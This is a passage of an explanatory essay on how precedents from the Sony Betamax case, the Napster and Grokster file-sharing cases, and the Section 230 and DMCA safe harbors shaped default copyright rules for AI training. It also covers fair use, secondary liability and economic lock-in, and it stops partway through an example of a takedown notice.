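# How rules made for video recorders, online platforms, search engines and book scanning became the default rules for AI

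## The legal ideas behind the four disputes

When a company trains an AI model on books, news articles and web pages, it copies them. American copyright law dates mostly from 1976, and the people who had to apply it to AI reasoned from four older disputes about new technology. The Supreme Court decided one in 1984, after film studios sued the maker of a home video recorder. Congress settled another with laws passed in 1996 and 1998 that shield online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Search engines copied web pages without permission and mostly won when the owners sued. Google scanned millions of library books, and the authors who objected lost their last appeal in 2016. These outcomes became working assumptions about what an AI developer may copy, who has to object, and who pays when an AI system produces an infringing text or image. Developers held most of these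 assumptions before any court had considered generative AI.

A settled rule is one that people treat as the rule and plan around, whether it came from a judgment, a statute or a custom that people stopped contesting. (A settlement agreement, by contrast, is a contract that ends a lawsuit.) Many settled rules are also default rules, which apply when nobody has chosen otherwise. For example, search engines index a website unless its owner tells them not to.

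### Copyright and fair use

Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public, or to authorize others to do so. The right to reproduce matters most for machine learning, because a copy can infringe even if no human ever reads it. Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words, images or sounds, and leaves facts and ideas free for anyone to use. An owner who sues must prove a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work, and the copier's good faith is no defense.

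According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner who wins an infringement case can seek statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Damages for a million eligible works would be at least $750 million, so anyone who copies in bulk without permission needs a defense.

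The main one is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. In section 107 Congress told courts to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education. Courts look here for transformative use, a use with a different purpose or character from the original's.
2. The nature of the copied work. A novel gets more protection than a factual report.
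3. The amount the copier took, and how important that portion was, relative to the whole work.
4. The effect on the potential market for the original or on its value. The plainest harm is market substitution, in which the new product replaces the copied work for its buyers.

Nearly all of these factors favor a critic who quotes two lines of a novel in a review, and they weigh against a shop that photocopies the novel for sale. In most litigated cases, some factors point each way. Courts weigh all four together on the facts of each case, without a formula. Fair use is a defense to a lawsuit, and no office grants it in advance, so a company that relies on it copies first and may wait years to learn whether the copying was lawful.

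### Direct and secondary liability

Someone who copies a work without permission is a direct infringer. Secondary liability is liability for infringement committed by someone else, such as a customer. The Copyright Act contains no explicit standard for it, but the Congressional Research Service describes two doctrines that federal judges developed. Vicarious liability applies to a party that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Courts have applied it to the owner of a venue where musicians gave infringing performances. Contributory infringement applies to a party that intentionally induces or encourages the infringement. For years, lower courts also applied it to anyone who knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it, but the Supreme Court rejected that broader rule in March 2026.

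AI makes it hard to tell direct liability from secondary liability. If a developer downloads a novel to train a model, the developer did the copying. But if a user asks the finished model for a picture of a protected cartoon character, a court could find that the user made the copy with the developer's tool, or that the developer's machine made it at the user's request. Much of the developer's legal risk depends on which description the court accepts.

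### Following and distinguishing a precedent

American courts follow *stare decisis*, the practice of standing by earlier decisions. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, and a court gives its own earlier decisions significant weight. Courts may also consult decisions that do not bind them. A judge who thinks an earlier case does not fit can distinguish it by showing that its result depended on a fact the new case lacks.

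Three Supreme Court decisions illustrate secondary liability. In *Sony* (1984), the video recorder case, the Court held that selling a device capable of substantial noninfringing uses does not by itself make the seller liable. The defendant in *Grokster* (2005) distributed file-sharing software that could, in theory, also carry lawful files. The Court distinguished *Sony* and held the distributor liable because it had actively encouraged infringement, for example by marketing to users of the music-sharing program Napster. In *Cox* (2026), record companies had won a $1 billion jury award against an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices of illegal downloads. The Court applied both earlier cases and did not let the verdict stand, because Cox had not encouraged infringement and internet access plainly has lawful uses.

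All nine justices agreed on that result but disagreed about how much the old cases had decided. The majority treated *Sony* and *Grokster* as establishing the only two grounds for contributory liability. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote that those decisions had left room for others. A ruling about video recorders thus became half of the test for internet providers, partly because later judges read it as a more complete statement of the law than the two concurring justices do.

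### Where an AI developer copies

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts until the model predicts text well. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes several points at which this process makes copies. The developer first downloads works, converts them to other formats and makes filtered subsets, often producing several copies of the same document. Developers also often keep a dataset for future projects and copy it to faster hardware before training. During training, the software feeds the works to the model in batches, making temporary copies that may or may not last long enough to count in law. If the model has memorized a work, the weights may themselves hold a copy, which the Office infers when a model can reproduce a passage that the user did not supply. When the model answers a user,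 its text or images may closely resemble a protected work, and some systems make further copies by fetching documents to help with the answer.

Each of these copies needs its own fair use analysis. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that no single fair use analysis can cover all training datasets, because the answer depends on how each system was built and used. Fair use at one stage can also depend on what happens at an earlier or later stage. In an example from *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), whether an output is fair use can depend on how the developer assembled the training data.

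### Why the default matters

In comments to the Copyright Office, the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag wrote that the web scraping that precedes training produces local copies of "millions or billions of copyrighted works". Nobody can negotiate with that many owners one by one. The default rule can either forbid copying until the owner agrees (opt-in) or allow it until the owner objects (opt-out).

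In an example with invented numbers, a developer wants works from 2 million owners, and each owner's works are worth $5 to it. The developer would have to spend $50 to find each owner and agree on terms. An owner would have to spend $20 to notice the copying and file an objection.

Under opt-in, asking everyone would cost $100 million for works worth $10 million. The developer therefore asks nobody and does not use the works, even if most owners would have accepted a dollar. Under opt-out, the developer copies everything. An owner who loses $10 from the copying will not spend $20 to object, so it goes ahead even though the owner loses more than the developer gains. If ten developers each run their own objection procedure, an owner who wants to be left out of all ten pays $200.

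With these numbers, almost everyone keeps the default, whichever it is. If a registry cuts the cost of asking to $2 an owner, asking everyone costs $4 million and paying each owner a dollar adds $2 million. The developer still comes out $4 million ahead, so the choice of default matters much less when asking is cheap.

The Copyright Office reports warnings that requiring licenses would stifle AI, because developers cannot practically obtain them for so many works. It also reports that others fear developers will use artists' entire bodies of work against their will to make competing products.

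### Lock-in

A default can outlast the reasons for it. Economists call this lock-in, when an early choice has become costly to reverse, whether or not it was the best one. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. Within a decade or so, rivals were selling machines that avoided the problem. One competing keyboard had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

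David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout, and a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its keys. As more typists learned QWERTY, it became cheaper for offices to use, and the growing number of QWERTY machines made the layout more worth learning. Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could change its keys cheaply, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David called the result "standardization on the wrong system".

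Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, put the mechanism into a model. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the numbers. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose technology A or B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. The preferred technology pays a newcomer 10 at the start and the other pays 8, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to what it pays. Write *n*A and *n*B for the numbers who have already chosen each. Someone who prefers B will still choose A when

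8 + 0.1 *n*A > 10 + 0.1 *n*B, that is, when *n*A − *n*B > 20.

Once A leads by more than 20, everyone chooses it from then on. Chance alone will eventually produce such a lead for one technology or the other. Early luck matters a lot, because a lead of just seven gives A about a two-in-three chance of taking the market.

Neither outcome is better for everyone in that version, but Arthur also built one in which an outcome is. Here everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B is worth 4 at first and gains 3. The first person chooses A because it is worth more at that point, and so does each person after. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had adopted it instead.

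*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) is the best-known reply. David had cited wartime Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found the experiments behind such claims dubious, pointed to ergonomic studies that gave Dvorak an advantage of two to six percent at most, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They later attacked Arthur's model as well, arguing that people can often see which technology will be better in the long run, and that a firm that owns the better one can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. If no one finds it worthwhile to switch, they argued, switching probably costs more than it gains, and the old standard is efficient.

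Puffert accepts that replacing QWERTY would not pay but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing lessons tipped the market. Both points seem right. QWERTY is poor evidence of a costly mistake, but it is better evidence that a choice can outlive its reasons. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) supports this reading with its finding that the layout was close to the best solution available in 1873 to a serious but temporary problem.

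Britain's small railway coal wagons are a stronger example of waste, and the law contributed to it. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger, railway-owned wagons and matching infrastructure would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate the owners. This rule had once protected wagon owners from abuse by the railways, but it became one of the main reasons change was so expensive. Little changed until the government nationalized the railways and the coal industry after the Second World War.

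David Collingridge looked at the same difficulty from the regulator's side in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) explains the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Regulators can easily change a technology in its early days, but they cannot yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it and change is slow and costly. In 1908 a government could easily have reshaped the automobile, but nobody could have foreseen the harm from leaded gasoline. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions whose mistakes are quick and cheap to find and undo. Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can estimate how much of it is worth buying. An inherited rule makes the dilemma worse, because people may already depend on the rule before the new technology arrives.

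Case law reinforces itself in a similar way. Hathaway argues in *Path Dependence in the Law* that under *stare decisis* each decision makes the next more likely to take a particular form, much as each typist who used QWERTY made the next more likely to use it. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, and so may be slower to notice that conditions have changed. *Path Dependence and Legal Development* adds that a rule's resistance to change also depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it. But legal rules can be changed in ways that a keyboard standard can't. Congress can amend a statute, the Supreme Court can overrule itself, and Hathaway argues that courts should relax precedent where its drawbacks are especially serious.

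Any rule that lawyers and developers carried over to AI raises three questions: which facts the rule depended on, whether AI shares them, and what it would cost to change the rule now. A judge who distinguishes a precedent asks similar questions about the facts but usually has less occasion to consider the cost of change. That cost matters because, as Liebowitz and Margolis explain, a rule that fits badly may still be worth keeping if replacing it costs more than it gains. For AI, the cost would depend on the models developers have already trained, the licenses they have signed, and the habits of millions of website owners who have never had to ask for anything different.

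## Home video recorders: the rule for tools that can be misused, 1976–2005

In 1975 Sony began selling the Betamax, a videotape recorder for the home. It had its own tuner, so it could record one channel while its owner watched another, and a timer, so it could record while nobody was home. On November 11, 1976, three weeks after the new Copyright Act became law, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony, its advertising agency and several retailers. They asked for damages and a court order that would either stop sales of the machine or force Sony to build one that could not record copyrighted programs.

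Sony had copied nothing itself, so the studios had to prove that its customers infringed copyright and that Sony was liable for it. *Campbell at 21/Sony at 31* (Litman, 2015) explains that the studios' lawyers thought they needed a customer among the defendants. With his agreement, they sued William Griffiths, a client of their own law firm who owned a Betamax. Griffiths testified that he had meant to build a library of tapes but found it too expensive. He still had tapes of some Universal programs only because the studios' lawyers had asked him not to erase them.

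Litman argues that Congress had never imagined such a suit. During the twenty years of work on the Act, witnesses talked at length about photocopiers and tape recorders, but nobody proposed making the manufacturers liable. In 1971 a congressman asked whether a bill against record piracy would reach his son, who taped hit songs at home, and a Copyright Office official told him it would not. But the 1976 Act gave copyright owners a broad right to reproduce their works, and its list of exceptions did not mention home taping, so judges could read the Act as either allowing or forbidding it.

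### The trial and the appeal

Much of the evidence at the five-week trial came from two surveys of several hundred Betamax owners, one by each side, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Most owners used the machine mainly for time-shifting, which means recording a program to watch it once later and then erasing it. In the studios' survey, 75.4 percent of owners did this at least half the time. In Sony's survey, 96 percent had recorded programs they would otherwise have missed. About four in five watched at least as much ordinary television as before, and 83.2 percent went to the movies as often as before. Many owners also kept tapes, and the average collection in the two surveys was between 25 and 32 tapes.

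The studios admitted that they had lost nothing so far, and their own experts conceded that time-shifting alone would do "not a great deal of harm". The studios were more troubled that "the copyright owner has lost control over his program". In 1979 the district court ruled for Sony, holding that recording free broadcasts at home for private use was fair use. The court added that even if it were not fair use, Sony was not liable for what buyers did, because it had only sold a product with many uses, like a typewriter or a camera.

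The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed in 1981. It accepted the trial court's facts but held that fair use requires a "productive" use, such as criticism or scholarship, and that recording a program to watch later does not qualify. It also held Sony liable because Sony sold the Betamax mainly for copying television, and virtually all television was copyrighted. It suggested that the trial court might order Sony to pay a continuing royalty instead of imposing a ban.

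### How the Supreme Court changed its mind

The Supreme Court needs four votes to hear a case, and this one got four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose clerk had advised her to leave the problem to Congress, cast one of them, according to *The O'Connor Papers*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project's technology policy blog. After the first argument, in January 1983, most of the justices favored the studios. O'Connor had written on a clerk's memo that home use "is simply not a productive use". Justice Harry Blackmun began drafting an opinion for that majority.

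Justice John Paul Stevens circulated a rival draft on the same day in June. He had already warned Blackmun that the Act set minimum damages of $200 per work even for innocent infringers. At that rate, a household that had taped fifty programs could owe $10,000. Stevens wrote that manufacturers faced "truly staggering liability". He wanted to hold that private copying is not infringement, but too few colleagues agreed, so he based his opinion on fair use instead.

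Blackmun also had trouble over proof of harm. Patry (2005), a copyright scholar who blogged about the justices' letters, describes one justice who was ready to reject fair use but wanted to keep the trial court's findings on harm. Blackmun offered to write that "unsubstantiated speculation is not enough", but he still lost his majority. O'Connor began working with Stevens, the Court heard the case a second time in October 1983, and on January 17, 1984 it ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Developers and judges later treated the rule as settled, but it had depended on one justice's change of mind. Band (2026), in *Three Decades of Supreme Court Copyright Decisions*, describes the outcome of *Sony* as far from inevitable.

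### Recording to watch later

The Court held that customers' time-shifting was fair use. Stevens reasoned that it was noncommercial and that copying whole programs counted less than usual against fair use, because the studios had already invited viewers to watch them free. He wrote that when copying is noncommercial, the copyright owner must show "some meaningful likelihood of future harm", and the studios had not shown this.

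This holding covered only free, over-the-air broadcasts, since nobody had raised cable, pay television or the swapping of tapes. Stevens did not decide whether keeping a permanent library of recordings was fair use, because time-shifting alone was enough to decide the case.

Stevens's opinion in *Sony* went much further than the facts required by saying that every commercial use is presumptively unfair. That presumption counted against newspapers, biographers and parodists, most of whom work for money. In 1985 the Court quoted it against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir, though O'Connor's notes suggest that the justices cared more that the manuscript was unauthorized and unpublished. In 1994, ten years after *Sony*, the Court dropped the presumption in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a case about a rap parody, and gave more weight to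 whether a use is transformative. Courts judging search engines and book scanning started from *Campbell*, while *Sony*'s protection for home copying stayed in place.

### Selling a machine that can infringe

The holding about Sony itself came from patent law. Suppose a company with a patent on a printing machine could sue anyone else who sold ink to its customers, on the theory that the ink helps people use the machine without a license. The patent on the machine would then give the company control of the ink trade. Congress therefore provided in the Patent Act that selling a "staple article", an ordinary product with substantial noninfringing uses, is not contributory infringement.

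The Copyright Act has no such provision. Stevens borrowed the patent rule, citing the "historic kinship" of patent and copyright law, and extended it to any copying equipment "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". He saw the same danger as in the ink example. The two studios' programs made up well under 10 percent of television, but a win would have given them control over a machine that no copyright covered and that other program owners were happy for people to use.

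Sony had evidence that some copyright owners accepted home taping. Officials from the professional sports leagues testified that they did not object to it. A Los Angeles educational station published a guide in which 62 of 107 programs allowed at least some taping. Fred Rogers, who made the children's program *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, called home taping a real service to families. Stevens counted this authorized recording as a lawful use of the Betamax, along with unauthorized time-shifting, which he found to be fair use. He declined to say how much lawful use is enough. His test depends on what a product can do, so a seller can pass it even if many buyers infringe.

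It also helped Sony that it did not supply the programs and that its contact with customers ended at the sale. Stevens used these facts to distinguish the case from earlier ones against a dance hall that hired infringing musicians and a company that sold an unauthorized film of *Ben Hur*. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, by contrast, has contact with its users every time they send a message.

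### The rules that lost

Blackmun's draft became the dissent. He would have made Sony's liability depend on how people used the machine. If a significant portion of the use was lawful, Sony would not be liable, and if virtually all of it infringed, Sony could be. Because he did not think time-shifting was fair use, only recording with permission and a few other uses would have counted as lawful. The trial court had never measured those uses, and he wanted to send the case back so it could do so. Sony's own survey found that sports made up only 7.3 percent of recordings, and Blackmun doubted that the leagues owned the rights to the broadcasts.

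He also thought the patent doctrine fit copyright poorly, since Congress had never mentioned it while revising copyright law. O'Connor's clerk had gone further and called Sony's reliance on it "bizarre", because the machine was meant to record television, most of which was copyrighted. Stevens's answer is more convincing about who would control the machine than about how people used it.

The deeper disagreement was about who should bear the risk of uncertainty, since nobody knew in 1984 what recorders would do to the film business. Stevens put the risk on the studios by requiring them to show that harm was likely. Blackmun would have put it on the copiers by requiring the studios to show only a reasonable possibility of harm. He argued that people who paid for recorders and tapes would also pay something to the copyright owners, so the studios had lost a market. This argument is partly circular,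 because any free use becomes a lost market once the law lets the owner charge for it. But Blackmun was right that a new technology's harm may be impossible to prove while the technology is young, which is when courts must decide.

He also suggested remedies that would have kept the recorder on sale, such as a royalty or a design that let broadcasters jam the taping of particular programs. Stevens replied that by collecting a royalty, the studios would still be licensing a monopoly over recorders that the law had never given them.

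Congress was considering a royalty at the same time. Litman counts seven hearings and nine bills between the Ninth Circuit's decision and the Supreme Court's. Both sides' bills exempted people who taped at home, but the film industry's would also have made manufacturers pay a royalty on recorders and blank tapes. Jack Valenti, the industry's chief lobbyist, told Congress that the VCR was to film producers what "the Boston strangler is to the woman home alone". A few minutes later he conceded that he owned a recorder and wasn't worried about being sued.

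Congress passed none of these bills. While the Ninth Circuit's ruling stood, manufacturers needed a new law from Congress and had a reason to accept a levy. After January 1984 they could sell recorders without paying a levy, and the studios needed a new law instead. Blackmun predicted this, writing that the decision gave Congress little incentive to act.

A levy was still workable, as the music business showed. When digital audio recorders arrived, record companies argued that *Sony* should not protect them, and manufacturers argued that it did. Congress adopted their compromise in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Makers of digital audio recorders had to build in copy controls and pay a royalty on machines and blank media. The royalty was shared among record companies, performers, composers and music publishers. In return, members of Congress insisted on a clear statement that consumers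 could copy music for noncommercial use. Litman says the copyright owners agreed because the concession seemed minor when *Sony* already made that copying presumptively fair.

So even after *Sony*, Congress could require payment for a copying technology instead of banning it or allowing it for free. But the levy applied only to a particular kind of machine. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit held that the law did not cover people downloading music files to computer hard drives, which by then was the copying that worried record companies most.

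### What the home video market proves

In the popular account of the case, the studios tried to stop a machine that later made them rich. Gary Shapiro, who led the Consumer Electronics Association, told the Los Angeles Times (*Betamax Legacy Plays On*, 2004) that all the technology that grew under the ruling had "benefited the content community". The copyright blog Copyhype (2014) calls this account a simplistic fable.

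Part of the lesson is correct. Home video became a major source of income for the studios, and the film business thrived alongside the machine Valenti had compared to a strangler. His forecast was wrong, and a court that had banned the Betamax because of it would have made a serious mistake.

It is much less clear that free taping produced the studios' home video revenue. That revenue came from prerecorded tapes, which the studios were already selling and renting before the ruling. Playing those tapes required a machine but not a tuner, and the studios told the Court that they had no objection to Sony's recorders without one. Taping probably helped, because people who bought a Betamax to record television could then also play rented films. Nobody can know how many of them would have bought a machine that only played tapes. The market's growth is also not evidence against a levy, which would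 have left recorders on sale at a somewhat higher price.

The lesson also doesn't generalize well. Recorders helped the studios because they could play tapes the studios sold. A copying tool that creates no demand for the copyright owner's product could do a lot of harm with no new sales to offset it.

Admirers of the ruling credit it with protecting two decades of innovation, from CD burners to the iPod, according to Litman's *The Sony Paradox* (2005). But the Los Angeles Times reported that companies had rarely used it to defend a new technology before the file-sharing suits. That is hard to interpret, because there would be few such cases whether the ruling deterred lawsuits or nobody needed it.

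### Napster and Grokster

Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music files from one another's computers. The files never passed through the company, but its servers kept an index of who had which song. When record companies sued, Napster relied on *Sony*. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit ruled mostly against Napster. It held that users were infringing because they offered their copies to strangers, unlike people who recorded television programs to watch later at home. The court agreed that *Sony* barred it from assuming Napster knew of infringement just because the system could be misused. But Napster knew about specific infringing files and had not blocked them from its index, though it could have. The court also found Napster likely to be vicariously liable, because it could police its users and benefited financially from what they did. It held that *Sony* did not protect against vicarious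 liability.

According to *Copyright Laws and Cases*, a set of course notes from Loyola University Chicago, Napster had assumed that the record industry would never sue ordinary listeners. From 2003 the industry filed about 30,000 such suits, most of which were settled. Twenty years earlier, the film lobby had told Congress that it had no interest in suing people at home.

Newer services such as Grokster distributed file-sharing software that worked without a central index, so they could not see what their users copied. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Grokster in 2004. It read *Sony* to protect a distributor that lacked specific knowledge of infringement at a time when it could act on that knowledge. Under that reading, a company's inability to see what its users copied helped its defense.

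In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously set the ruling aside. Justice David Souter borrowed another rule from the Patent Act, which makes a person liable for actively inducing infringement. Under the borrowed rule, someone who distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows. Souter cited the company's pursuit of former Napster users, its failure to develop any filter, and its advertising income, which grew with use. He added that the missing filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

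The justices disagreed about how much protection *Sony* still gave. Justice Ginsburg and two colleagues doubted that Grokster had shown enough lawful use. Justice Breyer, joined by Stevens and O'Connor from the 1984 majority, thought it had. He noted that perhaps 10 percent of the files could be shared lawfully, close to the share of recording that was authorized in the Betamax case. Patry (2005) predicted that the law would be unclear, with six justices in two opposed camps. He also asked whether the Betamax would have passed Souter's test, since Sony's advertisements had encouraged people to copy their favorite movies.

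Souter answered that Sony had urged buyers to "record favorite shows" or "build a library", and that neither was necessarily infringing. Encouraging a lawful use is not inducement, so the 1984 holding supports him on time-shifting. He needed the word "necessarily" for libraries because the Court had never decided whether building one was fair use. A company selling a new kind of copying tool may therefore not know what it can safely advertise until a court has ruled on whether its customers' uses infringe.

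## Online platforms: the safe harbors of 1996 and 1998

Unlike Sony, which had no ongoing contact with Betamax buyers, an online service stores its users' posts, shows them to strangers and can delete them. The rule for video recorders therefore did not settle what a service owes to someone harmed by a post. Congress responded with two safe harbors, or statutory shields from liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) covers most claims over users' posts, including libel, and protects a service even if it ignores every complaint. Section 512 of the Copyright Act, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added in 1998, covers copyright claims, but only for services that meet certain conditions.

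### Two libel suits

Libel law has long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper that prints a false and damaging letter is liable as if its own staff had written it. A bookstore is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the book contained. The Supreme Court explained in 1959 that a bookseller who had to inspect every book would stock only the few he had inspected.

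CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville, which allegedly described a competitor as a "new start-up scam". The publisher uploaded each issue directly, and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge compared the service to a library and ruled for CompuServe because the plaintiffs had no evidence that it knew or should have known about the statements.

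Prodigy, a competitor, presented itself as a family service. Its software screened posts for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" under contract enforced its guidelines and could delete messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its "Money Talk" board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy argued that nobody could review 60,000 messages a day by hand. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores. But he held that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to control content had made it a publisher.

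Together the two rulings made moderation risky, because a service that deleted insults became liable for the libels it missed, while one that deleted nothing was liable only for those it knew about. Ain doubted that networks would stop moderating, because he expected customers who wanted a family service to pay enough to cover the legal risk. His prediction was never tested. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's efforts to overturn the ruling. By then Congress was already working on a response.

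### Section 230

Section 230 began as a 1995 bill by Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, according to *Section 230* (2019), a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights advocacy group. Congress included the bill in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

Under the main provision of *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act*, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". A second provision protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Under these rules, Prodigy could have deleted some posts without becoming liable for the others.

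The protection depends on who counts as the content provider, which Congress defined as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Suppose a diner falsely claims on a review site that a restaurant poisoned him. The site is not liable, because the diner provided the claim. If the site's own staff wrote it, the site is the content provider and has no protection. The site also loses its protection if an employee adds the poisoning claim to a diner's mild review, because the site and the diner are then both partly responsible for creating the post.

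Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law. It therefore does not protect a website from copyright claims over pirated films that its users upload, so copyright needed a separate safe harbor.

### *Zeran v. AOL*

The text left open whether a service that knows about a libel and leaves it up is still protected. The case that decided this began on April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing. Someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to AOL the same day, but more advertisements followed. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He later sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly, failing to screen out new ones and refusing to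 post retractions.

Zeran argued that Congress had protected services only from liability as publishers, and that AOL was a distributor that knew about the libel because he had called to report it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument. He reasoned that anyone who passes on a libel legally publishes it, so a distributor is a kind of publisher and Section 230 covers both.

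He also reasoned that if a service became liable after notice, it would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about it. Because it could be liable for keeping a message up but not for taking it down, it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages", whether they were true or false. Moderators who looked for bad posts would also put the service on notice of more of them, so it would be safer not to look.

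FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that Wilkinson went well beyond the statute and its history by finding a broad purpose of promoting free speech in a law that Congress wrote to encourage the screening of adult material. But the statute does contain a policy of keeping the internet free of regulation, so Wilkinson did not invent that purpose. His reading of "publisher" is weaker, because Congress was responding to Ain, who had used the word as the opposite of "distributor". Even so, courts almost universally followed *Zeran*, which protects services more broadly than the *Cubby* rule, under which a service that knew of a libel could be liable for it.

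### Scientology on Usenet

Copyright owners were fighting online services at the same time. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic of the church, posted long passages by its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He used a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from his home for about 500 paying users. The board connected to the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. When Erlich posted a message, software automatically copied it onto both systems and then onto other Usenet servers. Netcom kept each message for eleven days.

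The holders of Hubbard's copyrights asked Klemesrud and Netcom to cut off Erlich's access. Klemesrud asked the holders to prove that they owned the works, and they refused. Netcom replied that it could not block Erlich without cutting off everyone on Klemesrud's board. The holders sued Erlich, Klemesrud and Netcom.

In *Religious Tech. Center v. Netcom On-Line Comm* (1995), Judge Whyte of the federal district court in northern California found that Netcom's computers had made copies, but held that Netcom had not directly infringed. He compared Netcom to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it. Direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation", he wrote, and Erlich, who posted the message, had caused these copies. Otherwise, the operator of every Usenet server that passed the message along would also be an infringer.

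Whyte held, however, that Netcom might be secondarily liable for contributing to the infringement if, once the owners had complained, it should have known that the postings infringed and could have taken "simple measures" to stop them. Netcom admitted that it had not looked at the postings, so he left this question for trial. He added that an operator would not be liable if it could not reasonably verify a complaint, perhaps because the user might have a fair use defense. That protected careful operators, but they could not know in advance how much checking a court would expect.

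### The 1998 bargain

*Netcom* was one trial court's opinion, and the Clinton administration had taken a harsher view. *Generative AI* (Samuelson, 2025), a keynote talk on copyright politics, recounts that the administration's 1995 White Paper treated online services as strictly liable for their users' infringements, even without knowledge or fault. Film, music and publishing companies wanted that rule. Telephone and internet companies replied that nobody could read millions of posts the way a magazine editor reads every page before printing it.

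The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* and Samuelson both describe the 1998 law as a "grand bargain". Copyright owners got broad new laws against tampering with the technical locks on their works. Online companies got the safe harbors of Section 512 in exchange for helping to remove infringing material. Users got something only at the end, when Senator John Ashcroft added a procedure for contesting removals.

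Section 512 covers four activities: transmitting material, caching it (keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery), hosting it for users, and linking to it, as search engines do. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a host must meet these conditions:

- It must designate an agent to receive complaints, publish the agent's contact details on its site and file them with the Copyright Office.
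- It must not know of the infringement, or of facts that make the infringement apparent. If it learns of either, it must remove the material promptly.
- It must not receive a financial benefit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It must remove material promptly after a proper notice. Congress set no number of days, whereas the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent.
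- It must adopt a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell users about it and reasonably carry it out. The statute does not define a repeat infringer.
- It must not interfere with standard technical measures, meaning tools for identifying or protecting works that copyright owners and service providers have developed together by broad consensus.

A host that meets these conditions owes no damages for what its users store, though a court can still order it to remove material or close an account. It does not have to monitor its service for infringement. If it searches its own files, it may learn of infringement it must then act on. This gives it some incentive to wait for complaints instead, as Wilkinson had worried.

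The conditions are optional, and a host that fails them can still argue that it did not infringe. In *Cox*, the 2026 case about an internet provider, the Supreme Court reasoned that the safe harbors are only a defense and create no liability of their own. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Sotomayor worried that internet providers now face little risk of secondary liability and so have little reason to keep meeting the conditions.

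### One notice, step by step

Suppose a photographer finds her picture of a flooded street on a stranger's blog. The blogger reproduced it to argue that she had staged the scene, so he may have a fair use defense.

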